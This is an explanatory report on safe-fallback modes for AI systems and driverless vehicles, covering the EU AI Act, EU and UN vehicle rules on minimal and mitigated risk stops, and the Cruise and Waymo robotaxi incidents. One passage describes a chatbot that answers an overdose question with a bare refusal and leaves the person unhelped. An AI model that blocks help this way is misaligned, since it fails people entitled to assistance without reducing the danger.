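# Mandatory safe-fallback modes for AI systems and how they can be specified and tested

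## What a safe fallback is and how it differs from suppression

A safe fallback is a specified lower-risk behaviour that replaces a system's normal operation when a stated condition holds. In many lifts, for example, if the motor overheats, the controller brings the cabin to the nearest floor, opens the doors and ignores further calls until the motor has cooled. The passengers have to take the stairs, but they can get out, whereas cutting the power at once would leave them stuck between floors.

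Engineers have built this kind of behaviour into railway signals and brakes since the nineteenth century. Rules and company policies for artificial intelligence now include it too. The condition that triggers it may be a failed sensor in a driverless car, a dangerous question to a language model (a system that writes text in reply to text), or a sign that the user is a child.

### The basic terms

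In the lift, the hazard (a possible source of harm) is a motor that may fail or catch fire with people aboard. The safe state is a condition in which the risk is acceptably low, which here means that the cabin is level with a floor, with its brake on and its doors open. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) compares how car engineers, NASA and the nuclear industry define such terms. It cites the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz's point that the safe state belongs to the thing being controlled, not to the computer controlling it. This matters for software because a lift computer can shut itself down correctly and still leave the cabin between floors.

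The trigger is the condition that starts the fallback, together with the means of detecting it. A missed trigger occurs when the fallback should start but doesn't, as when the motor overheats while a faulty sensor reports a normal temperature. A false trigger occurs when the fallback starts unnecessarily. Designers can often reduce one error by accepting more of the other. For example, a lower temperature limit catches more hot motors but also stops more lifts that have no fault. Engineers make the same trade when they wire industrial alarms so that current flows all the time and any interruption sounds the alarm. A broken wire then causes a false alarm, whereas with the opposite wiring it would go unnoticed until a real emergency.

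The exit condition is what must be true before normal operation may resume. For the lift, it might be a motor temperature well below the limit that caused the stop, since with a single limit the lift could repeatedly start, overheat and stop. Some of the definitions that Stolte and colleagues collected are stricter, and require a fail-safe system to hold its safe state and leave it only after some further measure, such as an external reset.

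### Systems that stop and systems that must carry on

A fail-safe system responds to a failure by moving to a safe state, which usually means that it stops working. A fail-operational system must keep providing a service, though engineers disagree about how much. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024), a review article, reserves "fail-operational" for systems that retain their full function after a fault and calls reduced function "fail-degradation". Kopetz requires only a "minimal level of service". His broader definition is more useful for fallbacks, because a system that can lose a part and carry on exactly as before doesn't need a lower-risk mode.

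"Off" is a safe state for a circular saw, because a stopped blade cannot cut anyone and the only loss is unfinished work. Switching off a ventilator that breathes for a patient endangers the patient, so its fallback has to be a simpler form of the same service, perhaps a fixed rhythm of breaths on battery power, with an alarm to call a nurse who can take over by hand.

The safe state also depends on what has gone wrong. Stolte and colleagues report that the nuclear industry defines a component as fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation. A lift with a hot motor should travel to the nearest floor, but a lift with a broken cable should grip the rails where it is, and in a burning building the nearest floor may be on fire. In a power cut, an unlocked electric door lets people escape while a locked one protects against theft, so someone has to decide beforehand which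 hazard takes priority.

### Six items of a complete specification

A specification has to settle six things before a second engineer can build from it and a third can test against it. These are the things an outsider would need to know to judge whether a fallback had worked, and the list is not taken from any single standard.

- Trigger: the condition that starts the fallback and the way the system detects it. For the lift this is a motor temperature above a stated limit, measured by a sensor in the windings.
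- Required behaviour: what the system does, in terms that an observer can check. "Go to the nearest floor, open the doors, accept no calls" passes; "enter a safe mode" does not.
- Time limit: how soon after the trigger the system must reach the safe state. A cabin that takes ten minutes to arrive has followed the other instructions and still failed its passengers.
- Exit condition: what must be true before normal operation resumes, and who or what confirms it.
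- Notice to the people affected: what they learn, and when. Passengers who hear that the lift is out of service will get out, while passengers who hear nothing may press the buttons and wait.
- Record: what the system stores about each event, such as the time, the temperature and the floor, so that an investigator can reconstruct it.

A log of fallbacks includes every false trigger but no missed triggers, because the system adds an entry only when it falls back. Counting missed triggers requires an independent source, such as accident reports or deliberate tests.

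### Suppression

Suppression reduces risk by banning, withholding, flatly blocking or secretly weakening a system, without providing a usable lower-risk service in its place. A ban legally prohibits selling or using the system. Withholding is a developer's own decision not to release it. In a flat block, the system is available but refuses a request and offers nothing else. Hidden weakening means the provider deliberately makes the system perform worse for certain users or on certain topics, without telling the users affected.

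A recent ban combines the two approaches. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the AI Omnibus, amends the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. From 2 December 2026 it prohibits AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. For providers, the ban is unconditional for systems intended for that purpose, which have no legitimate mode. Providers of systems that do have one, such as a general image generator, have a duty to control the output. The ban covers these systems only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

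Many of the safeguards that the regulation lists, such as refusal training and content filters, simply block individual requests. Whether a measure counts as suppression can therefore depend on how much of the system is considered. Car engineers face the same question with fail-silent components, which stop sending output when they fail. The function is lost unless a second component takes over. Similarly, a refusal can form part of a fallback only if it passes the user to a safer source of help.

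A saw that stops its blade provides no service, but the stop still counts as a fallback because it removes the danger, begins on a stated condition and ends on another. A chatbot that answers a question about a drug overdose with a bare refusal also stops, but this does nothing about the overdose, and a person with an urgent medical need is no safer than before. The provider has treated the chatbot as safe to stop, like a saw, when the person needs it to keep working, as a patient needs a ventilator.

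### When each approach has the better case

The main argument for a fallback is that it keeps the system's benefits for everyone outside the dangerous condition, and often some of the benefits for those in it. An outsider can also inspect a fallback by creating the trigger and watching how the system responds. This is a large advantage over hidden weakening, which works only as long as nobody notices it. The advantage is smaller over a ban or a withheld release, since it is easier to verify that a product is absent than that a trigger works.

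A rough calculation shows where the balance tips. Let *p* be the share of uses in which the dangerous condition holds, *m* the probability that the trigger misses it, *B* the benefit of an ordinary use and *H* the harm when normal operation runs on into danger. Leave aside false triggers, assume that the fallback itself does neither good nor harm, and set the value of suppression at zero. The fallback is then the better choice when

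(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *m* × *H*.

If the dangerous condition arises once in 10,000 uses and the trigger misses one case in ten, the system will keep operating normally in that condition once in 100,000 uses. A fallback is then better than suppression unless the harm from one such event outweighs the benefit of roughly 100,000 ordinary uses. The benefit is easily greater for a lift, but it may not be for a system that could help someone start an epidemic.

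Suppression is therefore sounder where no low-risk mode exists, or where nobody can detect the trigger reliably enough for the harm at stake. Reliable detection is hardest when people are trying to evade it. If a trigger misses one attempt in a hundred, someone who can make a hundred independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) similarly argue in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that no provider can guarantee complete protection against attacks on AI systems, because attackers keep adapting to the defences.

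The calculation overstates the value of suppression. It sets that value at zero, which is correct only if people who lose the system are no worse off than if it had never existed. Some of them will turn to a substitute with weaker safeguards, which moves the risk elsewhere.

### Vulnerable people and vulnerable settings

Most engineering definitions of these terms assume that a fault has occurred, but a fallback for a vulnerable context can start while every part of the system is working as designed, because it responds to a change in who is using the system or where.

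Vulnerable people include children, patients and anyone in acute distress. An answer that is harmless to most readers can harm them, or they may be less able to judge it and disregard it. In a vulnerable setting, such as a motorway, an operating theatre or the control room of a power grid, an ordinary error does unusual damage whoever the user is. The harm often falls on people who never chose to use the system.

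The two senses need different triggers. A system can usually detect a setting from measurements such as location or speed, but it mostly has to infer a person's age or state of mind from what they write or how they behave. Errors in this inference harm people either way, because a missed trigger leaves a child with the adult service and a false one gives an adult the child's version. The inference also requires personal information that the user may not have wanted to share.

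### What the EU AI Act specifies

General law settles little of this. The Act places its main technical duties on high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, as well as systems for listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. A general-purpose chatbot is not classed as high-risk unless someone uses it for one of those purposes.

Under Article 15(4), a high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. This is the only mention of fallbacks, so a provider who reaches the required resilience by other means does not need one. The Omnibus did not change the sentence on redundancy, as a copy from August 2026 on artificialintelligenceact.eu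 confirms.

Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, comes closer to describing a trigger. In the copy reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, fail-safe plans are mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when certain anomalies appear or when it runs outside predetermined boundaries. The second condition doesn't require a fault, so it could cover a vulnerable setting. But the provider still chooses the anomalies and boundaries, and recitals, as Nolte and colleagues note, are not strictly binding. They also point out that the 2019 ethics guidelines, on which the Act builds, suggested fallback plans in which a system switches from its statistical model to fixed rules or brings in a human. Such plans provide a reduced service, whereas the recital describes only an interruption.

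Article 14, on human oversight, requires in paragraph 4(e) that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*). This supplies one of the six items, a trigger (a person's decision), and outlines another, the behaviour. It gives no time limit or exit condition, requires no notice to the people affected, and leaves "safe state" undefined. Article 12, on event logs, partly covers records. The stop requirement suits the saw better than the ventilator, though providers have some leeway because the duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14(3) ties oversight to the system's "context of use", but neither article requires a system to behave differently towards vulnerable people.

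The Act leaves such detail to technical standards. According to Nolte and colleagues, the Commission had asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by 30 April 2025. The standards were late, and the European Union cited the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules in the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Articles 14 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review's summary. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

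The two articles will never apply directly to some of the machines for which fallbacks matter most. The Omnibus moved machinery, including saws, to its own regulation, which the Commission must supplement with matching AI requirements by 2 August 2028. In civil aviation, regulators need only take the Act's requirements into account when they write their own rules. Road vehicles also have separate legislation, which specifies the safe state for driverless vehicles as a stable stop, called the minimal risk condition.

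## The stop that European and UN rules require of driverless vehicles

European vehicle law specifies much of what the AI Act leaves open. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the type-approval of vehicles that drive without a driver's supervision. Type-approval is the official check that a vehicle design must pass before it goes on sale. The regulation covers robotaxis and delivery vehicles that stay within a predefined area, vehicles that run along a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves.

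Annex II of the regulation, on performance, covers all six items in the earlier list except the time limit. The regulation defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The vehicle reaches it through a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is "aimed at minimising risks in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition".

Both definitions require a stop, so a robotaxi that slows to 20 km/h and drives back to its depot has not reached the minimal risk condition, even if driving back is sensible. The regulation does allow a vehicle to keep driving with restrictions, such as a lower top speed, as an alternative to the minimal risk manoeuvre.

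The definition of the safe state mentions only crashes, so a vehicle stopped across the entrance to a fire station could satisfy it. It also requires the stop to reduce the risk of a crash but does not say to what level. A separate duty partly makes up for this by requiring the manufacturer to show that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk", meaning that its overall risk to occupants and other road users is no higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service.

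### What starts the stop

The automated driving system, the hardware and software that do the driving, must stop the vehicle when it reaches the limits of its operational design domain. This domain is the set of conditions the system was designed for. The system has to recognise rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, the type of road and, where relevant, the geographical area.

The manufacturer sets the limits on the conditions its vehicle can drive in, and so controls what triggers a stop. If it declares that its robotaxi works only in light rain, the vehicle will have to stop in every downpour. The vehicle will stop less often if the limits include heavy rain, but the manufacturer then has to show that it drives safely in those conditions.

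A failure that leaves the system unable to drive also triggers the stop, whether the fault lies in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle. The system has to diagnose its own faults and check whether it can still perform the whole driving task. After a fault that doesn't significantly affect its performance, it only has to respond safely and may keep driving.

After an accident, the system must "aim to stop" the vehicle and also aim to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The wording doesn't specify whether the vehicle should stay where it stops or then pull over to a safer place nearby. Pulling over clears the lane, but it is the wrong choice if someone is trapped under the vehicle, as a pedestrian was under a Cruise robotaxi in 2023.

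Passengers must also have a way to request the stop. If the manufacturer's safety concept includes an operator, on board or at a remote centre, that operator may request it too. The operator can also confirm a manoeuvre while the vehicle is stationary, but the system does all the driving.

A person's request to stop is valuable because it doesn't depend on the system detecting its own faults. If the self-checks miss a camera failure, the failure won't trigger a stop, but a passenger may notice the car drifting towards the kerb. An empty robotaxi or a driverless lorry lacks this protection unless a remote operator is watching. The regulation attaches no conditions to a passenger's request, so a nervous or drunk passenger can stop a vehicle that has nothing wrong with it.

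### Where the vehicle can stop

During the manoeuvre the vehicle must slow to a standstill "in the safest possible place taking into account surrounding traffic and road infrastructure". The system should aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s², which protects passengers from being thrown forward and gives drivers behind more time to react. It may brake harder after a severe failure. If the failure affects the brakes or steering, the manoeuvre must allow for what still works.

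The limit also determines how much road the vehicle needs. A vehicle that brakes from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* takes a time *v*/*a* to stop. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so the stopping distance is

*d* = *v*²/(2*a*).

A vehicle braking at 4 m/s² from 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) stops in about 3.5 seconds and 24 m. From 100 km/h, the time doubles to about 7 seconds, but the distance quadruples to 96 m. For comparison, the table also includes braking at 2.4 m/s² and 8 m/s². The regulation's default limit in normal driving is 2.4 m/s² for vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers, such as a driverless bus. Braking at 8 m/s² is close to full braking on a dry road.

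| Speed | At 2.4 m/s² | At 4 m/s² | At 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 14 m | 9 m | 4 m |
| 50 km/h | 40 m | 24 m | 12 m |
| 100 km/h | 161 m | 96 m | 48 m |

These distances start when the brakes take effect. If the system needs one second to detect the problem and respond, the vehicle covers another 14 m at 50 km/h or 28 m at 100 km/h.

The regulation requires the system to anticipate leaving its operational design domain, as well as to detect it, because the vehicle needs distance to stop. A robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h that starts to brake at the edge of its permitted area stops 24 m outside it, possibly in a place its makers never mapped. To stop inside, it has to start braking at least 24 m before the edge. A map makes this easy for a geographical boundary, but fog or a cloudburst can reach the vehicle without warning. If fog cuts visibility to 50 m, a vehicle travelling at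 100 km/h can't stop within the distance its cameras can see unless it brakes at almost twice the target rate.

A vehicle that stops within 24 or 96 m usually stops in its lane. This may be acceptable on a quiet street, but on a motorway it leaves a stationary vehicle in front of fast traffic, and in a tunnel or on a level crossing it may be worse than carrying on. To reach a better place, such as an exit 2 km away, the vehicle has to drive for another 72 seconds at 100 km/h, with enough working sensors, steering and brakes to do so safely. The safest possible place therefore depends on how much of the system still works. A vehicle that has lost one of several cameras may still reach the exit, while one that has lost its main computer may only be able to brake in a straight line.

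Because there is no time limit for stopping, one manufacturer could program a vehicle to brake at once in its lane and another could let it drive 2 km to an exit, and each could argue that it had chosen the safest possible place. An examiner would have to judge the choice afterwards, considering the traffic at the time and the equipment that still worked.

The rules on warning people are more definite. The system must signal to the people on board and other road users that it is about to stop, for instance with hazard lights. It must signal a major failure as soon as it detects one. If the safety concept includes a remote operator, passengers need an audio and video link to call that person. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock once it is safe, and passengers must have a way out of the stationary vehicle. If the car has stopped in a motorway lane, they may still have to decide whether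 it is safer to stay inside or get out, which is hard for a child travelling alone or someone who uses a wheelchair.

### Leaving the stopped state

The vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after the system's self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. After an accident, the confirmation must establish that the vehicle is in a safe operational state.

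Because self-checks alone are enough, a system that has just failed can clear itself to drive again. This is weaker than the fail-safe definitions mentioned earlier that require an external reset. Self-checks are reasonable when the cause is temporary, such as heavy rain, because a rain sensor can confirm that the weather has improved. They are less reassuring after an intermittent computer fault, which may vanish during the check and return once the vehicle is driving. The condition is also hard to apply when a passenger asked for the stop, since the cause may have been nausea or a frightening noise that no sensor can measure.

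If a vehicle has stopped in a bad place, an operator may ask the system to move it to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, using whatever performance remains. The manufacturer may also provide a slow manual mode, which a person on foot can use by remote control from no more than 10 m away with the vehicle in sight. These options are hard to reconcile with the main exit rule, because a vehicle that needs to move 100 m to a side street usually still has the fault that stopped it.

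### What the vehicle records

The system must log each start of a minimal risk manoeuvre and each arrival at the minimal risk condition. It must also log collisions, failures, emergency manoeuvres and messages to and from a remote operator. Every entry must include the date, time, GPS position, software version and, where appropriate, the reason for the event. The data must remain readable if the main power supply fails.

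An investigator can use the log to work out how long a stop took and how far the vehicle travelled. The timestamps only have to be accurate to within a second, which is precise enough for a two-minute drive to a motorway exit but coarse for a 3.5-second urban stop. The log also includes collisions, which can help an investigator find some cases where the fallback should have started but didn't. If the log shows a component failure and then a crash, with no manoeuvre between them, the fallback may have failed to start. The log doesn't have to record when a vehicle leaves the minimal risk condition, although it would include the restart of a driving system that had shut down.

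### Valet parking and the false trigger

Since 2022 the European Union has combined this fallback with a small-series scheme that allows no more than 1,500 registrations a year of each type of fully automated vehicle. The cap is a mild form of suppression because it keeps most of a possible fleet off the road however well the fallback works, but it also limits the damage from an undiscovered fault.

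*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opened the way to lifting the cap for automated valet parking, in which a driver leaves the car at a handover point and the car finds its own space, sometimes with help from sensors in the building. In exchange for unlimited sales, a new Annex V adds stricter rules. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, a speed from which it can stop in 9 m at the target braking rate. It must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path, whereas the general rules refer to "reasonably foreseeable" ones. If the design doesn't allow passengers, the car may move only when no person or animal is inside. The manufacturer alone remains responsible for meeting the annex, even when another company runs the car park.

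The car must go straight to the minimal risk condition if it recognises misuse or damage to itself. Under the annex, there are no grounds for a minimal risk condition if the car only appears to leave its operational design domain, for example because its position estimate is briefly wrong, and the system then confirms that it is still inside. The trip may then continue at once. Satellite positioning works badly inside concrete buildings, and without this rule a car could block a ramp every time its estimated position jumped to the other side of a wall.

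The rule sets no limit on how long the car may wait for the confirmation or how far it may travel while waiting. At 30 km/h, the car covers more than 8 m each second. A longer wait prevents more false triggers but lets the car travel further when it has left the permitted area. The manufacturer has to choose the length of the wait, and an examiner would need to know it to test for false triggers or late stops.

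Leaving the minimal risk condition is simpler in a car park, because a person can switch the car to manual mode and drive it away.

Annex V also prescribes test scenarios, which are specific about what the tester does. In one group, the tester places the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps and in the middle of a parking space. The car has to stop, and then continue once the tester has removed the object. Other scenarios deliberately break something:

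- The tester covers a sensor that watches the car's path, then uncovers it.
- The tester interrupts the wireless link to the building and, if necessary, waits until the system treats the loss as permanent.
- The tester disconnects the data from a sensor that the car needs at that moment.
- The tester creates a critical fault in the building's equipment or disables a relevant system in the car.

The expected results are much less specific. The car must react "safely" or "appropriately", and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria from the regulation's requirements. The manufacturer chooses the scenarios that fit its operational design domain, and the authority may ask for more. This lets an authority adapt the test to a particular car park, but two authorities could apply different standards to similar cars.

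The manufacturer also specifies the smallest relevant object, which the annex defines, without giving dimensions, as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A system that can detect a standing child but not a crawling one could therefore be tested with an easier obstacle than a system that detects both, unless the authority's criteria prevent this. None of the listed scenarios creates the brief positioning error that the rule on false triggers addresses, so the authority would have to request such a test.

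### The mitigated risk condition in the UN rules

In June 2026 the United Nations' vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 (document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137) is for countries in a 1958 agreement to recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States, which bring such rules into their national systems. Regulation No. 185 covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes and some light vehicles, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' database of vehicle rules.

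The UN texts call the safe state a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* records that, late in the drafting, a proposal to amend the global regulation replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is weaker because "mitigated" means only that the risk is lower than before, whereas "minimal" suggests the lowest risk the vehicle could achieve. The proposal kept a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² in the table.

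The UN rules prescribe the vehicle's behaviour less closely than Annex II does. They establish when a vehicle must reach the mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the final state looks like, according to a proposal for the official guidance that GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises. Under the proposed guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. The proposal's examples range from stopping in the lane or on the shoulder to leaving the motorway or driving to the nearest parking spot.

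The UN rules also cover vehicles in which a person may have to take over. An "ADSF-1" feature needs a fallback user, someone in the vehicle who resumes driving when the system requests it, while an "ADSF-2" feature works without one. With ADSF-1, the system has to check that the user is ready before it hands over control, as the security company AUTOCRYPT explains in *The UN GTR for ADS*. If no user is available or the user doesn't respond, for example because they have fallen asleep or fainted, the vehicle must go to a mitigated risk condition on its own, which makes the stop a second fallback after the handover request.

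Experts disagreed about what this means for the quality of the stop. Draft guidance had suggested that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard. SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, proposed a correction in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that would require both kinds of feature to aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after leaving the operational design domain. The case for an equal standard is strong, since a vehicle with no fallback user has nobody to move it from an unsafe place. But the drafting group had not fully explored how the two kinds of fallback differ, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a recommendation to leave an explanation out of the guidance until the next phase of work.

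That phase has begun with proposals to tighten the handover. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want the vehicle to skip the handover and stop by itself when too little time remains to hand over safely. They also want a user to count as ready only if they can physically reach the controls, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would prevent a missed trigger in which the system returns control to someone who is awake but has climbed into the back seat.

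### Evidence in place of fixed tests

The UN rules rely less on prescribed tests than the valet-parking annex does. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts depend less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management system, monitoring and reporting once vehicles are on the road, and a safety case, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Manufacturers still have to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and UNECE, the UN body that hosts the forum, requires performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless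 vehicles* reports.

This approach suits a fallback whose right outcome depends on the setting. A vehicle might pass a fixed test by pulling onto a hard shoulder, but the examiner would learn nothing about how it behaves on a road without one, and a manufacturer could tune its vehicle to a published list of scenarios. A safety case has to cover every road in the vehicle's operational design domain. But it gives outsiders no common pass mark. The law firm Sidley noted that the draft global regulation sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The result depends heavily on the manufacturer's choice of evidence and on whether the assessors have the skill and time to challenge it.

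Some developers now make that task harder by using a single AI model for the whole process from camera images to driving decisions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan has asked the UN group to consider specific rules for these "end-to-end" systems, because their decisions are difficult to inspect or reproduce and investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. The same difficulty would affect the European exit condition, because an operator cannot easily confirm that the cause of a stop has gone if nobody can identify it.

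Reports from the road should show where the safety case was wrong, provided they include fallbacks that went badly. One reportable event is an "ADS failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition when necessary". In *ADS* (2026), an April 2026 proposal to revise the text on this event, SAE objected that the regulation doesn't require a report when a vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, a term the regulation doesn't define. It also doesn't require one for conflicts that arise during the condition. SAE appears to have wanted the text to stay within the existing reporting duty.

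On that reading, a vehicle that stops just beyond a blind bend has carried out its fallback successfully, and the manufacturer need not report the stop as a failure. If another car hit it, the collision would probably be reported anyway, but a series of near misses might not be. Regulators would then hear much less about vehicles that stopped in the wrong place than about vehicles that failed to stop. But they most need information about stops in the wrong place, because the rules let manufacturers choose where their vehicles stop.

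The entry for SAE's proposal records no decision. In September 2026, the United Kingdom submitted a paper on questions still unresolved about the mitigated risk condition, including how to define it, how to assess its risks and what must happen afterwards. The paper also covered reporting and data recording after a stop, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN's guidance document, due before the forum in November 2026, can help authorities interpret the regulation, but changing the reporting duty would require an amendment.

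### Legal status

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The forum completed the drafting with its vote in June, but the United Nations (2026) still called the text a draft in its formal notice to governments on 30 July. That notice opened a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. It will not apply in countries that object or that give notice that they don't intend to apply it from that date. UN News estimated in June that the rules would take effect in "roughly one month", which was wrong for this regulation.

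A vote of the forum is enough to establish Global Technical Regulation No. 26, but each party then has to start its own process to adopt all or part of it, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A country that decides it cannot adopt the rules has to notify the forum in writing and give its reasons. China's representative told the UN working group in January that China was preparing a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until 31 July 2027. The guidance may include chapters on remote assistance and how a vehicle should behave after a crash.

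## Two robotaxi incidents in which the fallback caused harm or disruption

The European and UN rules both let manufacturers decide how and where their vehicles stop. Two robotaxi companies in San Francisco made opposite choices, and both caused problems. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over while she was still underneath it. In December 2025, many cars run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, stood at junctions during a power cut, waiting for remote staff to confirm that they could go.

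### The Cruise collision

Most of the evidence comes from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid robotaxi rides, but redacted parts of Exponent's. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines of the two reports and recommended assuming that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. The physical sequence of the crash is the most reliable part of the account because it is based on the car's own recordings and much of it counts against Cruise.

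At 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing Fifth Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The times below come from Koopman's timeline and start when the Cruise car touched her.

| Seconds | Event |
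|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman. |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead. Braking now would avoid her. |
| −0.25 | The car's software commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph (31 km/h). |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). The software registers a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
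| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her. |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back. |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, and it begins to slow. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest. |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at speeds of up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision based partly on what the car had hit and which side had taken the impact. As a precaution, it treated unidentified objects as possible pedestrians. But the woman was so close that the car's body hid much of her from the lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance, and the software got the side wrong. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the car drove on instead of making an emergency stop because of three errors, concerning the woman's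 location, the part of the car that hit her and the car's own position. The software selected an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre meant to take the car out of traffic and into a minimal risk condition.

The software detected a real collision and started a fallback almost at once, but it misjudged what had happened when choosing whether to stay put or pull over. A test that counted only missed and false triggers would have scored the event as a success.

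A different fallback ended the dragging. Cruise graded faults on a five-step scale. The car could finish its shift with a harmless fault, but had to stop in its lane after a total loss of the main driving system. The spinning wheel raised the car's fault grade, and the car slowed to a halt. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m). The software had still not recognised that someone was under the car, although a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

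Remote staff had no chance to intervene. The car moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Cruise's assistance centre in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the pull-over was already under way. Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier Cruise cars stranded in traffic may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane so quickly.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles that November. The recall notice, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), traces the defect to the collision detection subsystem, which could wrongly make a car pull over after a crash. Cruise updated its supervised test cars over the air and committed to repairing the driverless ones before they returned to service. The notice doesn't specify how an updated car behaves after a collision, so outsiders can't use it to write a test.

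By then the service had stopped. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, had suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on 3 October, yet Cruise left it out of its first written report to NHTSA. The car had recorded the fallback in detail, but regulators depended on Cruise to tell them about it.

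### Would a required manoeuvre have prevented the dragging?

A rule requiring a minimal risk manoeuvre after an accident would probably not have helped. The EU regulation, which doesn't apply in California, requires a car to stop after an accident and then carry out the manoeuvre. Cruise's car did both, and ended up stable and stopped with a woman underneath it.

The regulation's exit condition looks more promising, but it probably would not have kept the car stopped. If the halt at 1.78 seconds had counted as a minimal risk condition, the car would have needed confirmation that it was in a safe operational state before moving again. Under the regulation, the system's own checks can provide that confirmation. Those checks would probably have passed, because Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the car and the error concerned what was outside it.

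A narrower rule would have worked better. After contact with anything that might be a person, the car would stay still until someone had established where everyone nearby was. Koopman similarly argues that the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone under it, is unambiguous, and that a brief wait for remote assistance is worth the disruption to traffic. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The rule should also have worked despite the mistake about the side of the impact, because Cruise's software already treated unidentified objects as possible pedestrians.

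Staying stopped can cause harm too, since a car that remains in its lane after a minor collision may block an ambulance. The rule also relies on a person responding quickly, which Waymo's remote staff could not do two years later.

### Why Waymo's cars stopped at dark signals

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the commission's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. Some of the 829 cars must have stopped more than once, so accounts that reported more than 1,500 stalled cars were wrong. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on autonomously, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car.

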